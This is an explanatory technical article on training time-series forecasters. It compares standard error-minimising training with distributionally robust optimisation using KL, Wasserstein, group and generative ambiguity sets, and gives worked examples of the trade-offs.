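# Standard error-minimising training as the baseline for distributionally robust time-series forecasters

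## Two ways to train a forecaster

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past values. Grid operators use it to forecast electricity demand, and health agencies use it to forecast influenza cases. Most current forecasters are neural networks. Training sets a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) by comparing its forecasts for past dates with what happened.

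Forecasters are usually trained by empirical-risk minimisation (ERM), which selects the parameters with the smallest average error on the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is an alternative for cases where future data may differ from the training data. It selects the parameters that minimise the worst-case expected error over a set of distributions near the training distribution. To find out whether DRO is worth the extra effort, researchers compare the DRO model with a standard forecaster, trained by ERM with no robustness term.

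### Windows and errors

Training requires many examples, but a time series is one long record, so forecasters are usually trained on windows cut from it. Each window pairs a stretch of past values (the lookback) with the values that followed it (the horizon). The forecaster receives the lookback and outputs one number for each step of the horizon. The lookback may also include related series, such as temperature in a model of electricity demand. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) follows the common convention of a 96-step lookback and horizons of between 96 and 720 steps for most of its datasets. If each window starts one step after the previous one, a year of hourly readings (8,760 values) yields 8,569 windows with 96 past and 96 future hours.

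Two measures of error dominate the literature. Write y for a true value, ŷ for its forecast and m for the number of values forecast. Mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are then

MSE = (1/m) Σ (y − ŷ)²

MAE = (1/m) Σ |y − ŷ|

MSE squares each error, which gives large misses extra weight, so it can rank two forecasters differently from MAE. A forecaster that misses by 2 units at each of four steps has an MAE of 2 and an MSE of 4. One that is exact at three steps and misses the fourth by 6 has a better MAE (1.5) but a worse MSE (9). The choice of error measure matters especially for robust training, which aims to limit the damage in bad cases.

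### The standard objective

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the n training windows, w the parameters of the forecaster, and f(w, zᵢ) the loss on window i, which is usually the squared error of the forecast averaged over the horizon. ERM solves

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ f(w, zᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Standard error-minimising training gives each of the n training windows the same weight, 1/n. A heatwave that fills 2 per cent of the windows therefore has 2 per cent of the weight in the objective, however harmful a bad forecast during the heatwave might be.

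The case for ERM rests on the assumptions that the training windows are independent draws from one distribution and that future windows will come from the same distribution. Then the average loss on the training windows approaches the expected loss on new ones as n grows, provided the model class is not too flexible. Time series tend to violate both assumptions.

### Why past windows can mislead

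Consecutive windows overlap almost entirely. In the hourly example above, they share 191 of their 192 values. *Overlapping window tests for correlation and trend* (2026) states that consecutive windows of k observations have k − 1 in common, so the windows are dependent even when the observations are independent. In most real series the observations are dependent too. For example, demand at three o'clock is a good guide to demand at four.

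This dependence reduces the amount of information in the data, sometimes drastically. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (Gahtan and Bronstein, 2025) uses a classical approximation for series in which values k steps apart have a correlation of ρ to the power k. N such values contain about as much information as N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent values. With ρ at 0.8, 18,000 values are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. The paper's theoretical guarantee uses a stricter count, which includes only windows far enough apart to be almost independent. With the same correlation and a lookback of 32 steps, this leaves roughly 230 of about 18,000 windows.

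The training average is therefore a less precise estimate of expected loss than it would be with n independent windows, and comparisons between models on test windows have the same problem. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) simulated pairs of classifiers with equal true accuracy and tested them on windows that overlapped by 75 per cent. A conventional test that treated the windows as independent reported a difference in 16.9 per cent of the simulations, when it should have done so in about 5 per cent. On recordings from wearable sensors, going from no overlap to 75 per cent produced almost four times as many test windows but less than twice the information. These results are for classification, and Shi and colleagues caution that no single correction fits every dataset. Still, test windows that advance one step at a time overlap by far more than 75 per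 cent, so there is little reason to expect forecasting comparisons to be more reliable.

The other assumption, that the future follows the same distribution as the past, is no more secure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of financial markets, where changes in the economy, policy or technology can make future data differ substantially from the training data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) treats such change as normal. In its model, each period has its own distribution, which typically differs from those of all earlier periods, although periods close in time are often more alike.

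If that is right, equal weighting is only one of several options. Jeong and colleagues' analysis supports pooling all past data when most of the error comes from small samples, and giving recent data more weight when most of it comes from change between periods. An analyst who expects change can therefore adapt ERM without worst-case training. The standard forecaster does not include this adjustment.

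Zhao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change by what stays fixed. In temporal shift, the distribution of the series' values changes, such as their level or spread, but the relation between past and future stays the same. For example, if a town gains several thousand households, electricity demand rises at every hour, but the evening peak still exceeds the afternoon level by the usual proportion. A forecaster that has learned this proportion only needs to adjust to the new level.

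Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the future values. It would occur if the town's existing households replaced their gas boilers with electric heat pumps. Winters would be no colder, but cold days, which previously barely affected electricity demand, would now raise it sharply. Rescaling could not correct the forecaster because the relation it had learned between temperature and demand would no longer hold.

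Under the strict definitions, each kind of change occurs without the other. In real series the two can occur together (the heat pumps also raise average winter demand), and Zhao and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that they do. Other authors use different names. Wu and colleagues, for instance, call a change in the distribution of the inputs "covariate shift" and a change in the relation between inputs and outputs "concept shift".

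### The robust objective

DRO replaces the average over the training windows with a worst case. In the notation of Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, with z again standing for a window, the problem is

minimise over w: max over P in B(P₀, ε) of E_P[f(w, z)]

The parameters w and the loss f are the same as in ERM. P₀ is the nominal distribution, meaning the distribution of the training data. In practice it is usually the empirical distribution, which puts probability 1/n on each training window. P is any candidate distribution of windows, and E_P[f(w, z)] is the expected loss when windows come from P. The ambiguity set B(P₀, ε) contains every P whose distance from P₀, under a chosen distance measure, is at most ε. The budget ε sets how large a departure from the training data the model must withstand.

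For a given w, the inner maximum in the formula finds the distribution in the set under which that forecaster does worst. The outer minimum then selects the w whose worst result is least bad.

The two objectives can select different forecasters. In an invented example, 90 per cent of the training windows cover mild days and 10 per cent cover hot days. Forecaster A has a loss of 1 on mild days and 9 on hot days, for an average of 1.8. Forecaster B has losses of 2 and 3, for an average of 2.1, so ERM selects A. Suppose the ambiguity set includes every distribution in which the share of hot days is within 20 percentage points of its training value. The worst case for either forecaster is then a share of 30 per cent, where A averages 3.4 and B averages 2.3, so DRO selects B. If the limit is only 2 percentage points, the worst case is a share of 12 per cent. A then averages 1.96 and B averages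 2.12, so both methods select A.

When the budget is zero, the ambiguity set contains only P₀. The expected loss under P₀ is the plain average over the n training windows, so the DRO problem becomes the ERM problem, and the standard forecaster is a special case of the robust one. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses ERM as the baseline for robust methods in both its theory and its experiments, and the robustness penalty in its error bound for DRO also disappears when the budget is zero.

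Since P describes whole windows, past and future together, an ambiguity set can in principle cover both temporal shift and concept drift, depending on its design. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) credits DRO with this flexibility but describes the design of practically meaningful sets as an open problem. Li and colleagues point out that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible when the training sample is the only source of information, so the designer of a DRO forecaster must assume what kind of shift will occur and how large it will be.

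### What the standard forecaster is for

In the example of the hot days, DRO does better if the next summer has 30 per cent hot days, because B's average loss is then 1.1 lower than A's. If the share stays at 10 per cent, B's loss is 0.3 higher. An evaluation of a robust forecaster therefore has to test whether worst-case training reduces the error when the data shift, and measure how much it increases the error when they do not.

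Li and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of a DRO model in a shifted environment. One part of the bound falls as the budget grows, because the ambiguity set comes closer to the shifted distribution and eventually includes it. Another part rises, because protecting against more distributions makes the model more conservative. The corresponding bound for ERM includes the full effect of the shift but no penalty for conservatism. Because these are upper bounds, they show where a trade-off can arise, but only an experiment can show how large it is for a given series and model.

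Such an experiment needs both models' errors on two test sets. The in-distribution set consists of held-out windows from the same source and period as the training data. The shifted set comes from another period, place or regime, or contains deliberate alterations. Papers label the standard forecaster differently ("ERM" in the tables of Zhao and colleagues, "ML" in those of Wen and Yang), but its role is the same.

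The robust model's own score is not enough to answer either question, because forecast errors depend heavily on the data and the horizon. Zhao and colleagues trained iTransformer, a recent neural forecaster, by ERM on several public datasets. Its MSE was 0.061 for the temperature of an electricity transformer 96 steps ahead, and 1.501 for currency exchange rates 720 steps ahead. Without a comparison, a robust model's MSE of 0.4 could therefore be a large improvement on ordinary training or a serious loss.

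Even a comparison with the standard forecaster can mislead if it covers only shifted data, because the robust model may already be more accurate without a shift. An experiment in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) illustrates this, although it concerns regression in general and not forecasting. On perturbed test data with a quadratic loss, as the probability of a shift goes from zero to 0.25, the robust model's error rises from 0.982 to 1.377 and the ERM model's from 1.099 to 1.555. Without the ERM figures, the robust model's 40 per cent increase could be mistaken for a failure of robustness. The robust model is ahead by 0.178 at the highest shift probability, but it is also ahead by 0.117 with no shift. In this case, robust training did not reduce accuracy on unshifted data, and about two thirds of its apparent benefit under shift was an advantage it also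 had without one.

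## How robust training changes the objective

The general DRO objective allows different measures of the distance between a candidate distribution and the nominal distribution. The choice of measure determines which future conditions the worst case can include and how hard the inner maximum is to compute. Depending on the measure, robust training reweights existing windows, alters their values or generates new ones.

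### Reweighting windows with a Kullback–Leibler set

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose the nominal distribution gives each of n training windows probability 1/n, and a candidate distribution q gives window i probability qᵢ. The divergence of q from the nominal distribution is then

D(q‖P₀) = Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when every qᵢ equals 1/n and reaches its maximum, log n, when one window has all the probability. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed the ambiguity set that limits this divergence to ε. They showed that finding the worst case in this set is a convex problem with an explicit solution, which turns the min–max problem into a single minimisation.

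For a finite set of windows the solution takes a few lines. Let ℓᵢ be the current forecaster's loss on window i. The inner problem is to maximise Σ qᵢℓᵢ without exceeding the budget. With a multiplier τ for the budget and a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, the Lagrangian is

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − τ [Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ) − ε] − λ [Σ qᵢ − 1]

At the maximum its derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

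ℓᵢ − τ [log(n qᵢ) + 1] − λ = 0

It follows that qᵢ is proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ). Since the probabilities sum to 1,

qᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) reaches the same formula for a version of the problem that puts a fixed penalty on the divergence instead of a limit. The multiplier τ is usually called the temperature, and lowering it concentrates more weight on the windows with the largest losses.

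If four windows have losses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, the ERM objective is their average, 0.040. The table shows how the weights and the objective change as the temperature falls. The divergence is in nats because it is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Temperature τ | Weights of the four windows | Objective | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ERM) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.040 | 0 |
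| 0.2 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.23, 0.33 | 0.047 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.15, 0.62 | 0.070 | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.94 | 0.096 | 1.11 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.100 | 1.39 |

With τ at 0.05, the hardest window has 62 per cent of the weight, so the forecaster's parameters depend mainly on how well it predicts that window. As with the general objective, a budget of zero gives ERM. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) proves this for KL sets in language-model training. KL-DRO also coincides with ERM when all the losses are equal, because reweighting equal losses does not change their average.

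Some implementations fix the budget and others fix the temperature. The two are interchangeable for a given set of losses. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the divergence changes monotonically with the temperature unless all losses are equal, so each attainable budget matches exactly one temperature. But the losses change during training. If all four losses in the example fall to a tenth of their original size and τ stays at 0.05, the weight of the hardest window drops from 0.62 to 0.28, and the method is almost equivalent to ERM. To keep the divergence at 0.31 nats, τ would have to fall to 0.005. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) addresses this with a rule that updates the temperature during training.

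The training step changes little. ERM moves the parameters along the average of the windows' gradients (the directions in which each window's loss changes fastest), and KL-DRO moves them along an average weighted by qᵢ. But these weights depend on the losses of all n windows, and neural networks learn from small random batches. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2023) explains, for a related class of reweighting sets, the error that comes from computing the weights within a batch. With a batch of one window, that window has all the weight whatever its loss, so the method follows the ERM gradient.

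Larger batches reduce the error but do not remove it. In the four-window example with τ at 0.05, suppose each batch contains two different windows drawn at random. The hardest window's weight then averages 0.42 over all possible pairs, compared with 0.25 under ERM and 0.62 under the exact solution. A model trained this way is less robust than its stated temperature implies. Mehta and colleagues' algorithm, Prospect, corrects the error by storing a recent loss for every training example and computing the weights from the stored values. Their convergence proof covers convex losses, so it does not extend to neural forecasters.

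The weights depend only on the losses, so a window with a faulty meter reading gets as much weight as a genuine heatwave with the same loss. Hu and Hong identify an extreme case, in which the loss has a heavy right tail under the nominal distribution and its worst-case expectation is infinite for every positive budget. With squared error, this happens even when forecast errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than the normal. With a finite training set, the worst case is always finite, but a few outliers can still dominate it.

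A more basic limitation is that KL sets only reweight windows in the training data, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to something with zero nominal probability. KL-DRO can prepare the forecaster for a summer with more heatwaves if the record includes some. But if demand has never exceeded 50 gigawatts, no distribution in the set includes a window with demand of 55, however large the budget.

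KL-DRO adds little training time. In Wen and Yang's experiments on electricity data, it took 149 seconds to train on one graphics processor, compared with 143 seconds for the standard forecaster.

### Moving windows with a Wasserstein set

Wasserstein distances let the windows themselves change. They measure the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much probability moves and how far. Dou and Anitescu (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Correlated Data from Vector Autoregressive Processes*, use the common version that multiplies the probability moved by the square of the distance. With four equally likely windows, moving one by 0.2 gives 0.25 × 0.2², or 0.01, and moving all four by 0.1 gives the same value. A Wasserstein set that allows an average squared distance of up to 0.01 therefore includes both resulting distributions,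 while a KL set of any size excludes them because their windows differ from the originals.

This freedom makes the inner maximum harder. There are only n weights to find in a KL set, but a Wasserstein set includes distributions over infinitely many possible windows. Dou and Anitescu use duality to reduce the problem to a finite one. For windows z₁, …, zₙ and a budget ε on the average squared distance, the worst case takes the form

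minimise over u ≥ 0: uε + (1/n) Σ max over z′ᵢ of [f(w, z′ᵢ) − u‖z′ᵢ − zᵢ‖²]

Robust training moves each training window zᵢ to the position z′ᵢ where the loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved, is highest. It sets the penalty weight u so that the total movement fits the budget. If the budget is zero, no window can move.

Dou and Anitescu's proof assumes that the loss is concave in the data, so it does not cover squared error. For neural networks, researchers usually use an approximation called adversarial training. Each step first changes the windows in a batch in the direction that raises the forecaster's loss, within a limit on the size of the change. It then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered windows. Wen and Yang's Wasserstein baseline follows an algorithm by Staib and Jegelka that limits the changes with a mixed norm. This norm measures the change within each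 window and then combines the results across windows, so hard windows can change more than easy ones.

The approximation slows training. This baseline took 2,896 seconds to train, about 20 times as long as the standard forecaster. Wen and Yang also argue that relaxed Wasserstein sets make the trained model too conservative because they include many distributions that are inconsistent with the nominal one. Ordinary distance is a poor measure of what is plausible in a time series. Raising demand slightly at every hour of the day may change the series by the same distance as adding one implausible spike at three in the morning, and if the spike increases the forecaster's error more, adversarial training favours it.

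The effect of robust training also depends on which part of the window can change. A temporal shift, such as a town gaining households, raises both the lookback and the horizon. If only the lookback can change, the altered windows pair a changed lookback with the original horizon. Training on them makes the forecaster less sensitive to input errors, but does not provide examples of a series at a higher level.

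### Robust regression as penalised regression

For linear regression, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, solved the Wasserstein problem exactly. Let β be the vector of coefficients, and let δ be the budget, measured as the average squared distance that the inputs may move while the outputs stay fixed. The worst-case MSE is then

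(√MSE + √δ ‖β‖)²

where MSE is the error on the original data and ‖β‖ is a measure of the size of the coefficients. The robust problem is therefore a penalised regression, and the square root of the budget is the strength of the penalty.

If an input moves by Δ, the linear forecast changes by β·Δ, which is at most ‖β‖ times the length of the move, so a forecaster with small coefficients is robust to changes in its inputs. Across the whole dataset, moves within the budget can add at most √δ ‖β‖ to the root mean squared error. They add exactly that much when each input moves in the direction that enlarges its existing error, by a distance proportional to that error.

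The choice of distance determines the kind of penalty. If the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one predictor, ‖β‖ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the robust problem is the square-root lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero. With Euclidean distance, ‖β‖ is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. This penalty is closely related to weight decay, the usual penalty in neural network training, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. Both balance training error against the same measure of coefficient size, so apart from limiting cases, each robust linear forecaster under Euclidean distance is also the solution of an ordinary regression with some amount of weight decay.

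Robust training can select a forecaster with a higher error but a smaller coefficient, as an invented example with a single input shows. Forecaster A has a coefficient of 0.9 and a root mean squared error of 0.20, and forecaster B has a coefficient of 0.5 and an error of 0.22. ERM selects A, with an MSE of 0.040 against 0.048. When δ is 0.01, the worst-case MSE is (0.20 + 0.09)², or 0.084, for A and (0.22 + 0.05)², or 0.073, for B, so the robust objective selects B. Adding a penalty on the coefficient to ERM could lead to the same choice without DRO.

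How much difference this makes depends on the ratio of data to parameters. In one of Blanchet and colleagues' simulations, with 600 predictors and 700 samples, ordinary least squares (unpenalised ERM) had a test error of 699. Their robust estimator reduced it to 103, and a standard penalty, with its strength chosen by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out parts of the training data), reduced it to 100. The robust derivation gave a principled way to set the penalty without cross-validation, but it was no more accurate than the cross-validated penalty.

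Blanchet and colleagues' rule for the budget also shows that "robust" can refer to different risks. They choose the smallest δ for which the true coefficients remain plausible at a given confidence level. The resulting penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so with unlimited data the method returns to ERM. The rule is sensible protection against having too few samples, but it offers none against a change in the distribution after training, which more training data does not reduce.

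A standard forecaster is therefore at a disadvantage as a baseline if its weight decay is not tuned. If a robust forecaster beats a standard one that has no weight decay, or an arbitrary default amount, some of the improvement may come from ordinary regularisation. In the linear case, all of it could. For neural networks, the equivalence between robust training and regularisation is not exact, but limiting a network's response to small changes in its inputs is still a form of regularisation.

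### Reweighting groups

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, divides the training data into known groups and minimises the average loss of the worst one. With L_g as the average loss in group g, the objective is

minimise over w: max over q of Σ q_g L_g(w)

where the weights q_g can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The ambiguity set consists of every possible mixture of the groups. Mehta and colleagues describe such changes in the mixture as subpopulation shift, and point out that reweighting individual examples is the special case in which each example is a group of its own.

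For a fixed forecaster the maximum is trivial, since all the weight goes to the group with the largest loss. Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so group DRO adjusts the weights gradually. In the version that updates all groups at once, each step multiplies every weight by an exponential factor and rescales:

q_g ← q_g exp(η L_g) / Σₕ qₕ exp(η Lₕ)

The step size η controls how fast the weights respond. The forecaster's parameters then move along the weighted average of the groups' gradients.

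Suppose the groups are households, offices and factories, with equal starting weights, losses of 1, 1 and 3, and a step size η of 0.1. After one update the factories' weight rises from 0.33 to 0.38. If the losses stay the same for ten updates, it reaches 0.79. The exponential is the same as in KL-DRO, but here its effect accumulates, so a group's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher than the others', with no budget to limit it. Recovering ERM requires starting each weight at the group's share of the training data and setting η to zero.

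Pooling windows into groups protects the method from single outliers, because one faulty reading has little influence on a group's average. Pooling does not help when a whole group is inherently unpredictable. If factory demand depends on orders that the forecaster cannot observe, the loss on factories stays high whatever the parameters. Group DRO then gives the factories nearly all the weight, and forecasts for households and offices become less accurate with little improvement for the factories. When a large network fits every training window almost perfectly, all the group losses are close to zero and the weights make no practical difference.

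The main obstacle in forecasting is that the method needs a group label for every training window, though not for test windows. Time series usually come with timestamps and sometimes with a location or customer type, but rarely with labels for the conditions that matter most, such as a recession or an epidemic. Analysts often date such periods only in retrospect, and a long window may begin in one and end in another. Calendar labels are available but often unhelpful, because next year will have the same share of Mondays as this one. Grouping by region or customer type makes more sense if the mix of regions or customers may change. Otherwise someone has to infer the groups from the data, and the robustness then depends on whether the inferred groups resemble the future shift.

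### Generating difficult windows

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. DRO can use such a model to search over the model's parameters instead of over all distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2025) proposed an algorithm of this kind called D-DRO. Its successor, GAS-DRO, extends the approach to other generative models, including variational autoencoders, which compress data into a few variables and then reconstruct the data from them.

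D-DRO uses a diffusion model. During training, the model receives real windows with varying amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise. It can then generate a window by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. GAS-DRO calls the error of the noise predictions the reconstruction loss, J(θ), where θ stands for the diffusion model's parameters. The ambiguity set contains the output distribution P_θ of every diffusion model whose reconstruction loss on the training data is at most ε. The robust problem is

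minimise over w: max over θ of E[f(w, x)], with x drawn from P_θ and J(θ) ≤ ε

Training begins with a diffusion model fitted to the training data in the usual way. An inner loop then tunes it to produce windows that the current forecaster finds hard, by maximising

E[f(w, x)] − μ J(θ)

The first term is the forecaster's expected loss on generated windows. The second is a charge for poor reconstruction of the real ones, at a price μ. The first term is awkward to optimise, because the diffusion model affects it only through random samples. Wen and Yang therefore borrow a technique from reinforcement learning, which relies on the identity

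∇E[f(w, x₀)] = E[f(w, x₀) ∇log P_θ(x₀, …, x_T)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, x_T is the initial noise and x₀ is the finished window. In practice, the algorithm generates windows, measures the forecaster's loss on each, and makes the denoising sequences that led to high losses more likely. Their experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant that limits how much any update can gain from changing a sequence's probability. They tune only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps to save time.

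After each update of the diffusion model, the algorithm adjusts the price:

μ ← max{μ − η(ε − J(θ)), 0}

If the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget, μ rises and the next update puts more weight on resembling the real data. If the loss is below the budget, μ falls and the next update puts more weight on finding difficult windows. Wen and Yang set the budget ε to 0.015 and the step size η to 0.01. A reconstruction loss of 0.025 would therefore raise μ by only 0.0001 per update, so the budget needs many updates to take effect unless μ starts at a suitable value.

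When the inner loop ends, the tuned diffusion model generates a new dataset, and the algorithm updates the forecaster's parameters to reduce its average loss on this dataset. This retraining step is ordinary error minimisation, with every generated window weighted equally. The robustness comes from how the algorithm produced the windows. The inner loop then starts again with the updated forecaster.

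These windows can lie outside the range of the training data because GAS-DRO bounds the KL divergence in the opposite direction from KL-DRO. KL-DRO limits D(P‖P₀), which is infinite if P includes anything P₀ excludes. Wen and Yang show that the reconstruction loss, plus terms that do not depend on θ, is an upper bound on D(P₀‖P_θ), which is infinite only if P_θ excludes something P₀ includes. For example, if P₀ gives probability 0.25 to each of four training windows, and P gives probability 0.2 to each of them and to a fifth, unseen window, then D(P‖P₀) is infinite, but D(P₀‖P) is log(0.25/0.20), or 0.22 nats.

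The divergence in this calculation is 0.22 nats whether the fifth window is a plausible heatwave or a physically impossible series of readings. A bound in this direction guarantees that the generated data still cover the training data, but not that the additional windows are realistic. Their realism depends on what the diffusion model has learned and on how little the inner loop changes it. Using only 15 denoising steps and small updates may therefore contribute to robustness as well as save time.

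The convergence theory also has gaps. Wen and Yang prove that the inner loop approaches the worst case in the set as the number of iterations grows, and that the whole algorithm approaches a point where further small changes bring no improvement. The first proof assumes that each update exactly maximises the penalised objective for the current μ, which a few steps of PPO on a neural network do not guarantee.

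The budget needs tuning, as in other forms of DRO. Wen and Yang found that errors on shifted data were lowest with ε near 0.015. Smaller values kept the generated windows too close to the training data, and larger ones trained the forecaster for irrelevant conditions. Unlike in KL or Wasserstein DRO, shrinking the budget does not recover the standard forecaster, because even a well-trained diffusion model makes some reconstruction errors and so no model satisfies a budget of zero. At the smallest budget that any model can meet, the forecaster trains on ordinary samples from a diffusion model fitted to the data. This is close to the augmentation control, which uses synthetic data without the worst-case step. A comparison between GAS-DRO and the standard forecaster therefore combines the effects of synthetic data and worst-case training.

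Training with GAS-DRO takes considerable computing time, 1,897 seconds with a diffusion model and 494 seconds with a variational autoencoder. Forecasting afterwards takes the same amount of computation for every method, because the forecasters share the same architecture and GAS-DRO uses the generative model only during training.

Other methods put a generative model inside an older kind of set. P-DRO uses one to represent the worst case in a KL set, and DRAGEN searches a Wasserstein ball in an autoencoder's latent space. Wen and Yang argue that both methods still have the restrictions of their sets, so P-DRO cannot go beyond the range of the training data and DRAGEN must approximate a difficult Wasserstein problem.

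### Dependent and drifting data

KL and Wasserstein sets do not require overlapping windows to be consistent with a single series. With 96 past and 96 future hours, a single reading appears in up to 192 windows. Adversarial training can give it a different value in each of them, and KL-DRO can raise the weight of one window while lowering that of its almost identical neighbour. The sets therefore include distributions of windows that no actual series could produce, and these can only make the worst case more pessimistic.

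One solution is to model the dependence explicitly. Dou and Anitescu do this for vector autoregressions, in which the next value of several related series is a linear function of their current values plus noise:

y_{t+1} = A y_t + ξ_t

The observations y depend on one another, but the noise terms ξ are independent draws from one distribution. Dou and Anitescu first estimate the matrix A by regression. They then build a set of noise distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the observed residuals, and a set of matrices whose columns are each close to the estimated ones. The worst case is taken jointly over both sets. Because the residuals depend on A, changing the matrix also changes the centre of the noise set.

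This construction separates two sources of error that a set of whole windows combines. The noise set covers larger or differently distributed shocks. The matrix set covers errors in the estimated relation between past and future, and can also cover some concept drift if it is large enough. But Dou and Anitescu choose its size from the uncertainty of the regression, so by default it covers only estimation error. Their method is for making a decision that depends on the next value of the series, not for training a forecaster. The finite reformulation again needs a loss that is concave in the uncertain outcome, so the method does not carry over directly to a neural network with squared error.

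Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann (2025), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, note that earlier work on DRO for time series generally assumed a particular structure, such as a vector autoregression, a Markov chain (where the next state depends only on the current one) or switching between regimes. They assume only that the distribution moves by at most a Wasserstein distance of ρ from one period to the next. An observation from 100 periods ago may then come from a distribution as far as 100ρ from the one to be predicted.

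Keehan and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball around a weighted version of the past data as their ambiguity set, with older observations counting for less. Choosing the weights means trading off error from drift against error from small samples, as in Jeong and colleagues' analysis. Keehan and colleagues measure the amount of usable data by the effective sample size, 1/Σwₜ², where wₜ is the weight of the observation from period t. If each weight is 99 per cent of the next more recent one, a very long record counts as only 199 equally weighted observations. They derive the weights that best balance the two errors, and familiar schemes such as a fixed window of recent data and exponential smoothing are special cases. The ball must also grow with the drift to keep the same level of confidence.

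Unlike Dou and Anitescu, Keehan and colleagues assume that the observations are independent once the distributions are given, so their method handles drift but not serial dependence. It also reduces to a different non-robust objective when the size of the ball is zero, a weighted average of past losses with more weight on recent data. If the method beats a standard forecaster that weights all periods equally, the gain could come from the weighting, the worst-case step or both. Adding an ERM model with the same time weights to the comparison would separate the two effects.

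## What robustness costs when the data have not shifted

Robust training protects against conditions that may never occur. Two differences in error measure the price of this protection and its benefit:

in-distribution cost = robust model's error − standard forecaster's error, on the in-distribution test set

shift gain = standard forecaster's error − robust model's error, on a shifted test set

A positive in-distribution cost counts against the robust model and a positive shift gain counts in its favour, but either can be negative. In the earlier example of mild and hot days, ERM selected forecaster A and DRO selected forecaster B. The in-distribution cost is 0.3, and the shift gain is 1.1 if the share of hot days rises from 10 to 30 per cent. If the share will either stay at 10 per cent or rise to 30, B has the lower expected loss when the probability of the rise is above 0.3/(0.3 + 1.1),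 or about 21 per cent.

### Training error and held-out error

ERM has the lowest average training loss by definition, because that is the quantity it minimises. Suppose that both methods choose from the same class of models, that both find their optimum, and that the ambiguity set contains the nominal distribution. Then

average loss of the ERM model ≤ average loss of the DRO model ≤ worst-case loss of the DRO model ≤ worst-case loss of the ERM model

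The first inequality holds because ERM minimises the average, the middle one because the nominal distribution is one of the distributions considered for the worst case, and the last because DRO minimises the worst case. The cost on the training data therefore cannot exceed the difference between the two minimised objectives. In the hot-days example, the four values are 1.8, 2.1, 2.3 and 3.4, so the cost is 0.3 and the upper bound is 0.5.

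Training a neural network seldom reaches the optimum, so the first inequality can fail in practice. If a robust network has a lower average training loss than the standard one, the standard network was not fully optimised. The robust objective may have made the optimisation easier, but it cannot otherwise explain the lower loss.

With few training samples, ERM fits some of the noise, so a method that shrinks the parameters can forecast held-out windows better even without a shift. Suppose the true coefficient of a one-input forecaster is 0.5, and the input and the noise both have a variance of 1. With n independent training windows, the ERM estimate has an expected excess error (MSE above the noise variance) of about 1/n. A robust method that shrinks the estimate by 20 per cent, as Wasserstein DRO might, has an expected excess error of about 0.64/n + 0.01. The robust method therefore has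 a lower error than ERM with 10 windows (0.074 against 0.100) but a higher one with 1,000 (0.0106 against 0.0010).

The relevant sample size is the number of effectively independent windows, which can be a small fraction of the number in the dataset. It is therefore unsurprising when a robust forecaster has lower error than the standard one on data that have not shifted. This usually means that the standard forecaster was overfitting, which weight decay might also have corrected.

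### A forecaster for two regimes

With plenty of data, the loss of accuracy comes from compromise between regimes. In another invented example, a forecaster predicts the next value of a series as w times a single input with unit variance. Regime A makes up 90 per cent of the data and has a best coefficient of 0.9. Regime B makes up the other 10 per cent and has a best coefficient of 0.5, with the same noise. The forecaster has no input that identifies the regime, so it must use one coefficient for both. Its excess error is (w − 0.9)² in regime A and (w − 0.5)² in regime B.

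ERM minimises 0.9(w − 0.9)² + 0.1(w − 0.5)², which gives w = 0.86, the weighted average of the two best coefficients. The excess error is then 0.0016 in regime A and 0.1296 in regime B, for a weighted average of 0.0144. Group DRO minimises the larger of the two errors, which gives w = 0.70, halfway between the two best coefficients. The excess error is then 0.04 in both regimes. Group DRO's average in-distribution error is therefore higher than ERM's by 0.04 − 0.0144 = 0.0256.

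If regime B's share of the test data is p, the ERM forecaster's average excess error is 0.0016 + 0.128p, while the group DRO forecaster's stays at 0.04. The two are equal when p is 0.3. Group DRO therefore has the lower average error only if regime B is more than three times as common in the test data as it was in training.

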